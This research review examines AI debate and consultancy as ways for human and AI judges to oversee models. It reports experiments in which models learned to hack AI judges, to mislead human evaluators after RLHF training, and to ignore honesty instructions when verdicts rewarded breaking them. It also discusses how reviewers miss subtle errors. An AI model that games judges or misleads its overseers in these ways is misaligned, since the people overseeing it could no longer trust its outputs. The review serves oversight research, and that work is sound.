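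Finally, the statistical model treats the 369 verdicts as independent, ignoring differences between stories or debates. The interval from 2.9 to 14.2 therefore describes how much the result might vary with different judges, not with different mysteries or with scientific questions. Even debates without planted tricks contain rhetoric, since Carro and colleagues told their debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric".

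### No test of decorative images

None of the 68 debates contained a picture. Liu and colleagues left out biases that are difficult to create with text alone. In an earlier plan for the research, *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggested that researchers can generally limit debates between language models to text.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a decorative image can sway the judge of an AI debate. Some debate experiments use images, but as the subject of the debate. For example, Irving and colleagues designed a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, while the judge sees at most a single pixel. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a follow-up to their experiments with AI debaters and hidden images.

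In *Debating for Better Reasoning*, Adhikari and Lapata (2025) had AI models that can process images debate questions about pictures. The judge was a language model that could not see the pictures, so it relied on the debaters' descriptions and arguments. It was right about 59–61% of the time after debates and 47–60% after consultancy, depending on which models took part. Debate can therefore help a judge who can't see the picture, but this setup can't test whether a picture's decorative appeal sways a judge.

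The nearest laboratory evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' price comparisons, in which photographs moved the share of "true" answers by up to 9 points, about as much as Liu and colleagues found. But the participants judged twelve claims each, were told to go by intuition, and read no arguments. Zhang and colleagues note that people may be less engaged under these conditions than with one or two claims in everyday life.

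Researchers could adapt Liu and colleagues' design to images by attaching a decorative picture to one side's argument for some judges and to the other side's for others, and letting the opponent comment on it. If a photograph made one answer seem truer by 0.2 standard deviations, a judge who was otherwise guessing would choose that answer 56% of the time. An experiment would need about 600 judges to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift that small, roughly twice as many as read the manipulated debates in the original study.

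## Human judges with one AI adviser and with two opposed ones

Liu and colleagues tested only debates. Other researchers have compared debate with consultancy, in which people hear from a single AI adviser, to see whether an opponent makes people harder to mislead. In most of these comparisons, people judged more accurately after a debate. But none of the studies varied how the advisers presented their arguments, so they give only indirect evidence about whether vivid but irrelevant details sway judges.

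### Stories the judge has not read

In the earliest experiments, opposing arguments did not help people answer questions about a long text. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked people who knew the text to write a convincing argument for the right answer to a question, and another for a wrong one. People who had not read the whole text were no more accurate after seeing both arguments. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and people still did about equally well with or without the arguments.

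Michael and colleagues got better results from their longer, interactive debates. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after consultancies with a human consultant (*p* = .04). When defending the wrong answer, consultants persuaded the judge 40% of the time and debaters 16%. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the group of debaters changed over time.

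Judges saw more of the story in consultancy than in debate. Consultants revealed 5.8% of it on average, and pairs of debaters 3.5%. But a dishonest consultant could choose harmless passages and leave out the damaging ones, which an opponent who has read the story can quote in a debate. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant.

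Michael and colleagues also looked for reasons behind each wrong verdict. They judged that rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge in 8% of the errors in both debate and consultancy, which implies only two verdicts in each format. This is the closest any of these studies comes to counting cases of irrelevant persuasion, and it suggests that such cases were rare. However, the researchers could identify them only from transcripts and feedback, and judges swayed by style may not know it. Few of Liu and colleagues' judges could name the side that had used a manipulation.

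When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), so an opponent had little deception to expose. GPT-4 also quoted less of the story than people did and often repeated the same quotations.

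In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. To make it more persuasive, they had it write 16 versions of its argument for each turn and used the one that a second copy of the model rated most convincing. The questions were again about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. To keep the amount of argument equal, they allowed a consultant 300 words per turn and each debater 150.

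The study's 21 judges gave 953 verdicts in the test phase. They were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters did no better than those who only read a transcript, so the benefit came from what the debaters told the judge without prompting.

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, this time with AI judges. The judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, and less accurate ones when consultants were. This counts against the idea that any search for persuasive arguments will favour the dishonest side. But the setting favoured honesty, because software checked every quotation against the story and the judges were told to trust only the ones that matched. Khan and colleagues warn that without such a check, the dishonest debater could invent an alternative story in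 which the wrong answer was right.

### Judges who already have an opinion

People who judge real AI systems often know something about the subject, or think they do. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. They selected 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judge could question them over three rounds.

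The judges gave a verdict before and after each session, in 448 debates and 448 consultancies:

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

On the COVID-19 claims, debate ended 10 points ahead of consultancy overall (*p* < .01). The latest version of the paper adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage for debate of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, so the advantage on climate was apparently smaller.

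Debate made both mainstream judges and sceptics more accurate, by 7 points each. A single adviser made the mainstream judges less accurate and the sceptics more accurate, so debate's advantage over a single adviser was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not significant). Rahman and colleagues emphasise this difference, but it is uncertain. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated verdicts by the same person, the effect of the format did not depend significantly on the judge's views.

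The published results also imply that judges accepted the consultant's answer in about 84% of the sessions where it was right and 63% of those where it was wrong. In debate, the right answer won 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%. Adding an opponent therefore made wrong answers much less likely to win, but it also made right answers somewhat less likely to win.

When a consultant argued against a judge's correct first answer, the judge abandoned it about half the time. Mainstream judges changed from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancies, compared with 8.6% of debates. Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debates than after consultancies, although they were overconfident in both formats.

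This test was easy in one respect, because the judges had few emotional appeals to resist. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the persuasion methods in the transcripts. The debaters presented conflicting evidence for 67% of the claims, but they rarely used methods such as building rapport, encouraging empathy and telling stories. The results therefore do not show how well an opponent would have countered emotional appeals.

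### Debates with no hidden text

The advisers in all three successful studies so far had a text that supported their arguments. Carro and colleagues gave their advisers no text, so the advisers had to rely on what the model had learned in training. The researchers chose ten scientific and technological developments unfamiliar to most people, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. They recruited non-experts, about half of whom started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

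Each person chose the statement that seemed correct, read a debate about it and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = .028). In consultancy, where people had only one AI adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after), but people became more confident.

These tests compare people's answers before and after the session, so they are weaker evidence that debate is better than consultancy. From the percentages, about 92 people appear to have judged debates and about 80 consultancies. With groups of that size, debate's 9-point lead in final accuracy has a 95% interval from about −6 to 24 points. Debate's final accuracy of 57.6% is also compatible with guessing, since its margin of error is about 10 points.

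The people who read debates also began well below 50%, so some of them would probably have improved just by guessing again. The consultancy group began at about 50%, so guessing again would not have helped them on average. The experiment did not include a group that answered twice without reading anything, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the debate. Still, the result agrees with Rahman and colleagues' larger study, which makes it more credible.

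Carro and colleagues also tested whether the debates helped people answer related questions that had not been debated. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Afterwards, some people were asked whether an accident in 2000 had involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. People answered such questions correctly 58.4% of the time, almost the same as for questions the debate had covered. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but this accuracy was not significantly above chance, and the two conditions could differ by 13 to 15 points in either direction.

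Confident judges were right more often in these debates. When Carro and colleagues combined the single judges with people who later took part in group discussions, 61.3% of the verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75% among people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. The mysteries may have been more misleading, but planted tricks may also make judges surer of a wrong verdict. A developer who relied only on confident verdicts would need to know which explanation was correct.

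### Advisers that are usually right

The consultants in these studies were wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied a more realistic situation called open consultancy, in which an AI model gives the answer it prefers and people know that it is usually right. People can then do fairly well by accepting whatever the model says, but if they do, they provide no oversight.

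Recchia and colleagues think something like this contributed to an encouraging earlier result. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right if their conversation lasted more than one exchange. Many may have answered the questions whose answers they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. People can beat a model this way only while they know things it does not, and this advantage shrinks as models improve.

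Harder questions may also have made the conversations longer, so the pattern does not prove that people used this strategy. The strategy also can't explain why debate succeeded in the studies of hidden stories. Judges there knew nothing about the stories beforehand, and they could not simply defer to advisers who disagreed with each other. Prior knowledge is a more plausible factor in Rahman and colleagues' study, where judges were already right more than 60% of the time. Even there, people with a single adviser started with about as much knowledge and did not improve.

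In the first of their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The questions were difficult for non-experts, and the model, GPT-3.5, was right on 75% of them. All participants could question the model freely, but half first read two arguments it had written, one for each answer, which resembles a one-round debate without rebuttals. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. Neither group did better than the model alone.

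People who saw both arguments were more accurate than the others on the questions that the model got wrong (*p* < .001). They also moved less towards the model's answer in general. The researchers had not planned the accuracy comparison, so it needs repeating, but these are the questions for which oversight matters. The benefit was hard to see in the overall accuracy because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions.

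The same thing would have happened in Rahman and colleagues' study if their consultants had been right 75% of the time. If judges had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates they did in the study, accuracy after consultancy would have been about 72%, slightly higher than the 70% after debate. But they would also have accepted 63% of the consultants' wrong answers. A developer who wants correct answers today might therefore prefer the single adviser, while one who wants to train a model on the verdicts has more reason to prefer debate, because accepting wrong answers rewards the model for giving them.

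In the second experiment, people who checked an adviser's claims were slightly less accurate than the adviser itself. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-generated questions to guide their research. Accuracy was 73% with the lists and 74% without them. Ten other people who did the research without any AI advice were right 73% of the time.

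On average, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong. The increase was smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help somewhat. But Recchia and colleagues suspect that people trusted the conclusion more whenever they found support for any of the claims behind it, which would be confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

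If that explanation is right, true but irrelevant statements could be more harmful than they look. Suppose an adviser argues that macadamias are related to peaches and mentions that macadamia trees are native to Australia. A careful judge could look up where the trees come from, find that the adviser was right and trust the adviser more, although the fact has nothing to do with the conclusion. An opponent could point out that it is irrelevant before the judge spent time checking it, but this experiment had no opponent.

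Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested only simple methods, and that their results imply little about more elaborate ones such as full debates. As of their 2025 preprint, they knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with open consultancy by a leading model.

### Better on average, but still open to tricks

Debate could improve accuracy because an opponent can supply missing evidence, expose a false statement, explain why a true one is irrelevant, or remind the judge that there is another side. In the studies with hidden stories, the benefit seems to have come mainly from supplying missing evidence, since the most common problem in consultancy was that a dishonest adviser had withheld it. A judge who gets this evidence may still be as easily swayed by polished wording as before.

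A debate judge cannot accept both answers, so debate protects against a general readiness to say "true". Consultancy, with its single adviser, does not. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges accepted the adviser's answer 73% of the time although it was right only about half the time, and a decorative photograph could make them accept it more often. But a trick that helps one side of a debate more than the other can still change the verdict.

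Liu and colleagues estimate that a manipulation multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.45, which suggests how much that could matter. The table applies this figure to the debates in the other studies, assuming that only the debater with the wrong answer uses a manipulation and that it works equally well in all of them.

| Questions and advisers | Consultancy | Debate | Debate with a manipulation on the wrong side (estimate) |
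|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, people | 74% | 84% | 78% |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% | 84% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 62% |
| Scientific developments, Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% | 48% |

When the debaters could show the judge decisive quotations, debate would lose 4 to 6 points to the manipulation but remain better than ordinary consultancy. On the COVID-19 claims, the manipulation would remove most of debate's advantage, and on the scientific developments, all of it. Debate can therefore help on average even though planted rhetoric changes verdicts. The real losses might be smaller than these estimates, because Liu and colleagues' debaters could not reply to the manipulation itself, or larger if a debater found a more effective trick.

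The estimates do not show that consultancy would be safer. A dishonest consultant could use the same manipulation with nobody to object, and no study has measured how many extra verdicts this would win. To find out, researchers would need to give some judges a debate and others a single adviser, and add the same manipulation to half the cases in each format. If an opponent helps judges resist the manipulation, the manipulation should win fewer extra verdicts in debate. If debate only gives judges more information, they would still be more accurate after debates, but the manipulation would shift their judgement by the same amount in both formats.

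## Whether training would teach AI systems to use these effects

The debaters in Liu and colleagues' experiment used rhetorical tricks because the researchers told them to. A developer who trained debaters on judges' verdicts wouldn't give that instruction, but the debaters might learn similar tricks anyway, because this training rewards whatever wins.

### How verdicts can reward decoration

A model in training may add vivid but irrelevant details to a few of its arguments, perhaps because human writers often do. If those arguments win more often than the plain ones, training will gradually make the model add such details more often. This can happen without anyone asking for it and without the model planning to mislead the judge.

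In a simple version of this process, the model adds vivid but irrelevant evidence to an argument with probability *π*, and doing so raises its chance of winning by *Δ*. On average, each round of training changes the log-odds of adding such evidence in proportion to *π*(1 − *π*)*Δ*. This change is about 1/25 as large when *π* is 1% as when *π* is 50%. Training therefore reinforces the habit slowly at first if it is rare, and cannot reinforce it if the model never tries it.

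Verdicts also reward correct answers, but how strongly depends on the judge. Suppose the debaters choose their own answers, and a debater with the right answer beats one with the wrong answer 52% of the time. Being right then raises the chance of winning by 4 points, from 48% to 52%. A trick that added 8.6 points, the average shift in Liu and colleagues' experiment, would increase the reward by more than twice as much. If judges were right 88% of the time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, being right would add 76 points, and the trick would matter much less. Even then, adding a decorative detail might be easier for a model than working out the right answer.

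Tricks may also be easier to learn than correct reasoning because the same trick works on many questions. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where they trained models on mathematics problems. When they used only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for correct answers improved quickly on those problems but less on new ones. A model rewarded by an AI judge kept more of its gain in reward on new problems. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

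### When both debaters learn the trick

The table shows how often the honest debater would win in an invented example. The example assumes that the honest side wins 52% of plain debates, that a trick raises the win rate of whichever side uses it by 8.6 points, and that the effects are additive.

| | Dishonest debater argues plainly | Dishonest debater uses the trick |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater argues plainly | 52% | 43% |
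| Honest debater uses the trick | 61% | 52% |

Each debater wins more often by using vivid but irrelevant evidence, whatever the opponent does, so training would push both to use it. The honest side would again win 52% of the time, so verdicts would be no less accurate than before. If only one debater then stopped using such evidence, its win rate would fall by 8.6 points.

Liu and colleagues never gave both sides a manipulation, so the 52% in the bottom right corner is an assumption. The trivia experiments give it some support, because photographs stopped raising belief when every claim had one. But in Salerno's experiment, people who saw gruesome colour photographs responded less to the strength of the defence. If decoration on both sides distracted the judge from the evidence in this way, accuracy would fall towards 50% even if neither debater gained an advantage.

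The two sides' tricks can also cancel on average without cancelling in each debate. In the earlier model, a judge with a discrimination of 1 chooses correctly 76% of the time. Suppose that the effect of each side's decoration varies between debates, independently of the opponent's, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge's accuracy would fall to 74%, or to 69% if the standard deviation were 1.

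Debates also become unbalanced if a trick helps false claims more than true ones. Jargon may be such a trick, since Cruz and Lombrozo found that it made circular explanations more satisfying but did not do the same for complete ones. If a trick gave the dishonest debater 13 points and the honest one 4, both would still benefit from using it, but the honest debater would win only 43% of the debates in which both used it. Other techniques may help true claims more. In debates where software checked the quotations, Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

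Honesty norms could also upset the balance, because an honest debater who refused to use irrelevant material would win 43% of the time against an opponent willing to use it. If one model plays both sides, training it not to use such material might affect both roles equally, but the verdicts would still reward either side for using it.

### An assistant without an opponent

When developers train a single assistant on human ratings, it has no opponent whose tricks could offset its own. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges accepted about 84% of the adviser's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones. If a trick multiplied the odds of acceptance by 1.45, roughly what Liu and colleagues estimate for debates, these figures would rise to 88% and 71%. The assistant would earn more approval with the trick whether it was right or wrong, and the advantage of being right would shrink from 21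 percentage points to 17. Nobody has measured the multiplier for single advisers, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Annotators often compare two responses from the same model. This doesn't restore the balance of a debate, because neither response points out the other's errors and a user eventually sees only one. Kenton and colleagues trained a model this way, using an AI judge that chose between two solutions. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness.

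Human ratings have similar weaknesses. Besides length and persuasiveness, Liu and colleagues mention that annotators may favour responses that agree with their own views, which can teach a model to flatter. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, frontier models are known to exploit the biases of reward models, which predict people's ratings, and this contributes to flattery. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on a website's upvotes wrote long responses of lower quality.

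Wen and colleagues tested whether training on such rewards makes a model more convincing to people without making it more correct. They trained small models, now several generations old, to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers and ten students with programming experience then judged the models' work from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer, with the story in front of them, and the students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

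| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preference ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness hardly improved. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the later outputs, so carelessness does not explain their mistakes. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and supported them with cherry-picked or invented evidence that people found more convincing, and this evidence looked relevant rather than decorative.

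A later post on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, cast doubt on how much the experiment shows about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code and found that it had shortened the stories so much that about 87% of the training examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but had no way to check whether it was right.

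Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preference ratings, this time with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. Wen and colleagues had told them that limiting the reward model's information was deliberate, because human evaluators often lack information too.

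The correction is incomplete, since Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. They also accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' feedback. But their result fits the earlier point about how much being right is rewarded. A model that cannot find the right answer can earn more reward only by becoming more convincing. When the model could read the story, training on the same kind of ratings made it more accurate.

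### Models tuned to persuade

Some researchers have optimised models to persuade people, which gives a better idea of what such training would find. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with a total of 76,977 British adults, in which AI models tried to change people's opinions on political issues. The researchers used more than 56,000 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind. They then had models write at least 12 replies for each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

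With open models, this selection moved people's opinions by a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. One small model's total effect rose from about 6 points to 9. The gain was only about 0.6 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, perhaps because their replies varied less and so gave the reward model less to choose from. Training models to imitate successful conversations had no significant effect.

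The selected replies from open models contained about 1.2 more factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared instructions, telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, ahead of approaches such as storytelling. Telling it to appeal to moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. According to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), the density of factual claims accounted for about half of the explainable variation in persuasion between models.

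This is evidence against the idea that optimisation would mainly produce vivid stories, at least in political conversations. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information. In a debate, an opponent limited to 150 words a turn could dispute some of these claims, but not all of them.

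### Debaters trained against AI judges

In the experiments that trained AI debaters, the judges were AI models rather than humans. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024) trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could see only through quotations. The training made the judge's verdicts more accurate. However, the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the debaters could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers.

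Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its answer. One copy solved a competition-style mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker AI judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. Each copy's score was its share of the votes, so if six votes favoured the solver, the solver scored 0.75 and the critic 0.25. For comparison, they trained one model on the judge's votes without a critic, and another on the true answers.

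| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the true answers. The larger benefit came after accuracy peaked, when training without a critic led to falling accuracy even as the judge's approval kept rising. When training was only 30% complete, about 90% of answers already contained one way of misleading the judge that had nothing to do with the mathematics. The researchers never changed the judge, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial as the solutions changed.

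With a critic, accuracy levelled off instead of falling, and the judge's verdicts remained about as closely related to the truth as before. This stability would be especially useful to a developer who lacked the true answers and so could not tell when to stop training. However, the comparison was not quite even, because the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate for debate and spent about half of each batch training the critic, so the solver learned more slowly. Slower learning may explain some of the delay in judge hacking, but it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

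The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but the critic still sometimes relied on emphatic formatting and exaggerated language. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters.

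This is the clearest example so far of debaters learning to add decoration without being told to. In most runs, the critic's instructions were to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and it ended up behaving like a critic instructed to attack. The reward also led a solver instructed to give wrong answers to ignore that instruction and solve the problems. An honesty norm that exists only in a debater's instructions therefore seems unlikely to last if verdicts reward breaking it.

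The researchers also let the solver reply to the critic in a test with a deliberately weakened judge. Both sides then used emphatic formatting and language, as expected from the worked example. Even so, the judge's verdicts followed the truth more closely than when the critic had the last word. The two sides' emphasis may have partly cancelled out, or the solver's reply may have contained useful mathematics, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

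According to Google DeepMind's summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, its researchers tolerate a dishonest critic because they plan to keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They care about the critic only because it improves that answer, and they compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. In the main experiment, the solver's answers did not show the misleading behaviour that developed without a critic, although they still skipped steps. A critic's use of vivid but irrelevant evidence would matter more if a person used the debate itself to make a decision.

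Kenton and colleagues also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which had a less favourable result. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with unfounded objections, and judge hacking got worse during training. A solver can improve even as judge hacking gets worse, because it still gains by being right as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the problems when training began, and they had limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, which may explain why debate worked better for them.

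### How quickly judge hacking develops

Judge hacking can begin after surprisingly few verdicts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics problems with AI judges and no critic, in 12 pairings of model and judge. In all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded acceptance rates, the judge accepted more answers by the end of training, with the rate rising from 57% to 91% in one pairing. Average accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points in any pairing.

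Wang considered hacking to have begun once a judge accepted 30% of the kind of wrong answers it would have rejected at the start. This took between 13 and 49 training steps on average, depending on the pairing. Each step used 64 answers, so the judges had assessed roughly 800 to 3,200 answers by then. Khan and colleagues collected 953 verdicts from people, so human judges could supply feedback on this scale. But Wang's judges gave graded scores, which contain more information than a choice between two answers.

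Judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were eventually hacked less (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The best judge ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers, and the others accepted between 76% and 99%. Wang could not establish whether the speed of hacking depends on the judge's ability or on how far the judge is ahead of the model. The judge was at least as large as the model in all but one pairing, whereas debate is meant for judges who are weaker than the systems they supervise.

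Some of the wrong answers that fooled these judges looked ordinary. In one, every step was correct until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Judge hacking therefore does not require vivid but irrelevant detail, and a judge who learned to ignore such detail could still miss a plausible mistake.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues describe a more general version of this problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Training on human feedback discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so a growing share of the remaining errors are ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 80. If training removes those 80 and leaves the other 20, reviewers will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the work is sound.

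Training on judges' verdicts could favour subtle decoration over obvious decoration. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it less often than other judges. If they chose it less often because they noticed the trick, training would favour tricks that people do not notice. Using several reviewers would not necessarily help, because Bowkis and colleagues expect people to share some biases.

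The example with 100 errors also shows a limit of the argument, because the model makes no more undetected errors after training than before, and its work is better overall. Training makes things worse only if it also creates new undetectable errors, or if reviewers become overconfident and check less. Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument about AI systems that do safety research, not an experiment on debate, and they acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. Their argument is strongest for questions where nobody can later find out who was right. On other questions, developers can measure how often judges are wrong and look for patterns in their mistakes.

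### From AI judges to people

None of these studies observed a trained debater using decorative or vivid material on people. The debate-training experiments used AI judges, while the experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Hackenburg and colleagues involved people but no debates. Khan and colleagues came closest, because their human judges read arguments selected for persuasiveness. But an AI model selected those arguments, and the researchers did not train the debaters on verdicts.

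Tricks that work on an AI judge may fail on people. Bold type and exaggerated accusations, for example, could easily irritate a human judge. Wang found that even AI judges of similar size differed greatly between model families in how thoroughly they were fooled.

Researchers could expose debaters to human weaknesses more directly by training them against a model that predicts human verdicts, as Irving and colleagues suggested. Hackenburg and colleagues used a similar predictor, a reward model, to select replies, and those replies did change people's opinions. Researchers could count how often debaters trained this way use decoration as training proceeds, then test with new human judges whether the decorated arguments win more often when the opponent can reply. To learn whether debaters would use decorative images, they would also have to let the debaters choose pictures during training.

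## What judges can do: warnings, checklists, panels and AI help

If debaters can learn which irrelevant details win verdicts, developers could make judges harder to sway without changing the debate itself. Researchers have tried AI judges, panels of judges, and discussion between judges on AI debates. The evidence on warnings, slower judgement and training comes mostly from people judging single claims. That setting is easier in one respect, because a person who becomes more sceptical of everything will accept fewer false claims, while a debate judge still has to choose one of two answers.

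### Warnings

A warning acts on the last step of the effect, where people take how easily they process a claim as a sign that it is true. Some evidence suggests that people can partly correct for this. Repetition had less effect on people who knew how many of the statements were true, and on people who could attribute their feelings to something else. But Liu and colleagues cite research in which AI labels, generic warnings and information about sources did not adequately protect people from persuasive AI-generated content.

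A general warning would probably help a debate judge even less. Telling the judge that some arguments may be misleading could make both answers seem less true. If the judge's confidence in each answer drops by the same amount, the verdict stays the same. The warning improves the verdict only if the judge can tell which side to distrust more.

In the earlier model, a judge with a discrimination of 1 chooses correctly 76% of the time in plain debates. If a trick makes the wrong answer seem truer by 0.5, accuracy falls to 64%. Suppose a warning leads the judge to look for the side that used the trick and mark its answer down by 0.5. A judge who always identifies that side returns to 76%. A judge who identifies it 60% of the time, and marks down the honest side the rest of the time, reaches 66%. A judge who picks a side at random reaches 63%, slightly worse than with no warning.

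The main difficulty is therefore spotting the trick. Few judges in Liu and colleagues' study could name the side that had used one. Judges could be warned about the specific picture or phrase, but someone would have to find it first. Even then, the warning might not work, since instructions to disregard particular evidence have had mixed results in court.

Encouraging judges to be accurate doesn't help them identify which feelings to distrust either. Liu and colleagues paid their judges a small bonus for correct verdicts, but the judges were still swayed. A larger bonus might do more.

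### More time and practice

In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) tested trial judges on general reasoning and on legal problems, including some about anchoring and hindsight. They concluded that judges, like other people, usually decide intuitively and only sometimes override their intuition by deliberating. Hiring experienced adjudicators for AI debates would therefore not be enough by itself. Guthrie and colleagues want judges to check their intuition, but consider removing it from judging both impossible and undesirable. Their proposals include more time, written opinions, training with feedback, and checklists.

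With more time, a judge can reconsider a first impression. King-Nyberg found that photographs had less effect on slower answers, but nobody has shown that slowing people down reduces the effect. Slower judging also produces fewer verdicts for training, and AISI lists this trade-off as an open question.

A rough calculation shows when slower judging is worth the extra time. If a share *p* of verdicts is right and the errors are independent, the number of verdicts a developer needs to reach a given level of certainty is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* − ½)². At 60% accuracy, the developer needs about 2.4 times as many verdicts as at 65%. Slower judging that raised accuracy from 60% to 65% would therefore be worthwhile even if each verdict took twice as long. The case for slower judging is stronger if the quick verdicts are wrong because a trick sways everyone, since collecting more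 quick verdicts would only repeat the error.

Judges may not need extra time on every question. AISI cites research suggesting that people should ideally decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, and asks whether they do this when judging AI outputs. In a debate, the judge would also have to recognise how hard the question is. A trick that makes a hard question feel easy would encourage the judge to decide quickly when the question needs more time.

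Practice with feedback could change what people infer from how easily they take in a statement. In Unkelbach's experiment, such practice taught people to distrust statements that were easy to read. Liu and colleagues gave their judges one practice round with immediate feedback, which was evidently too little to make them immune.

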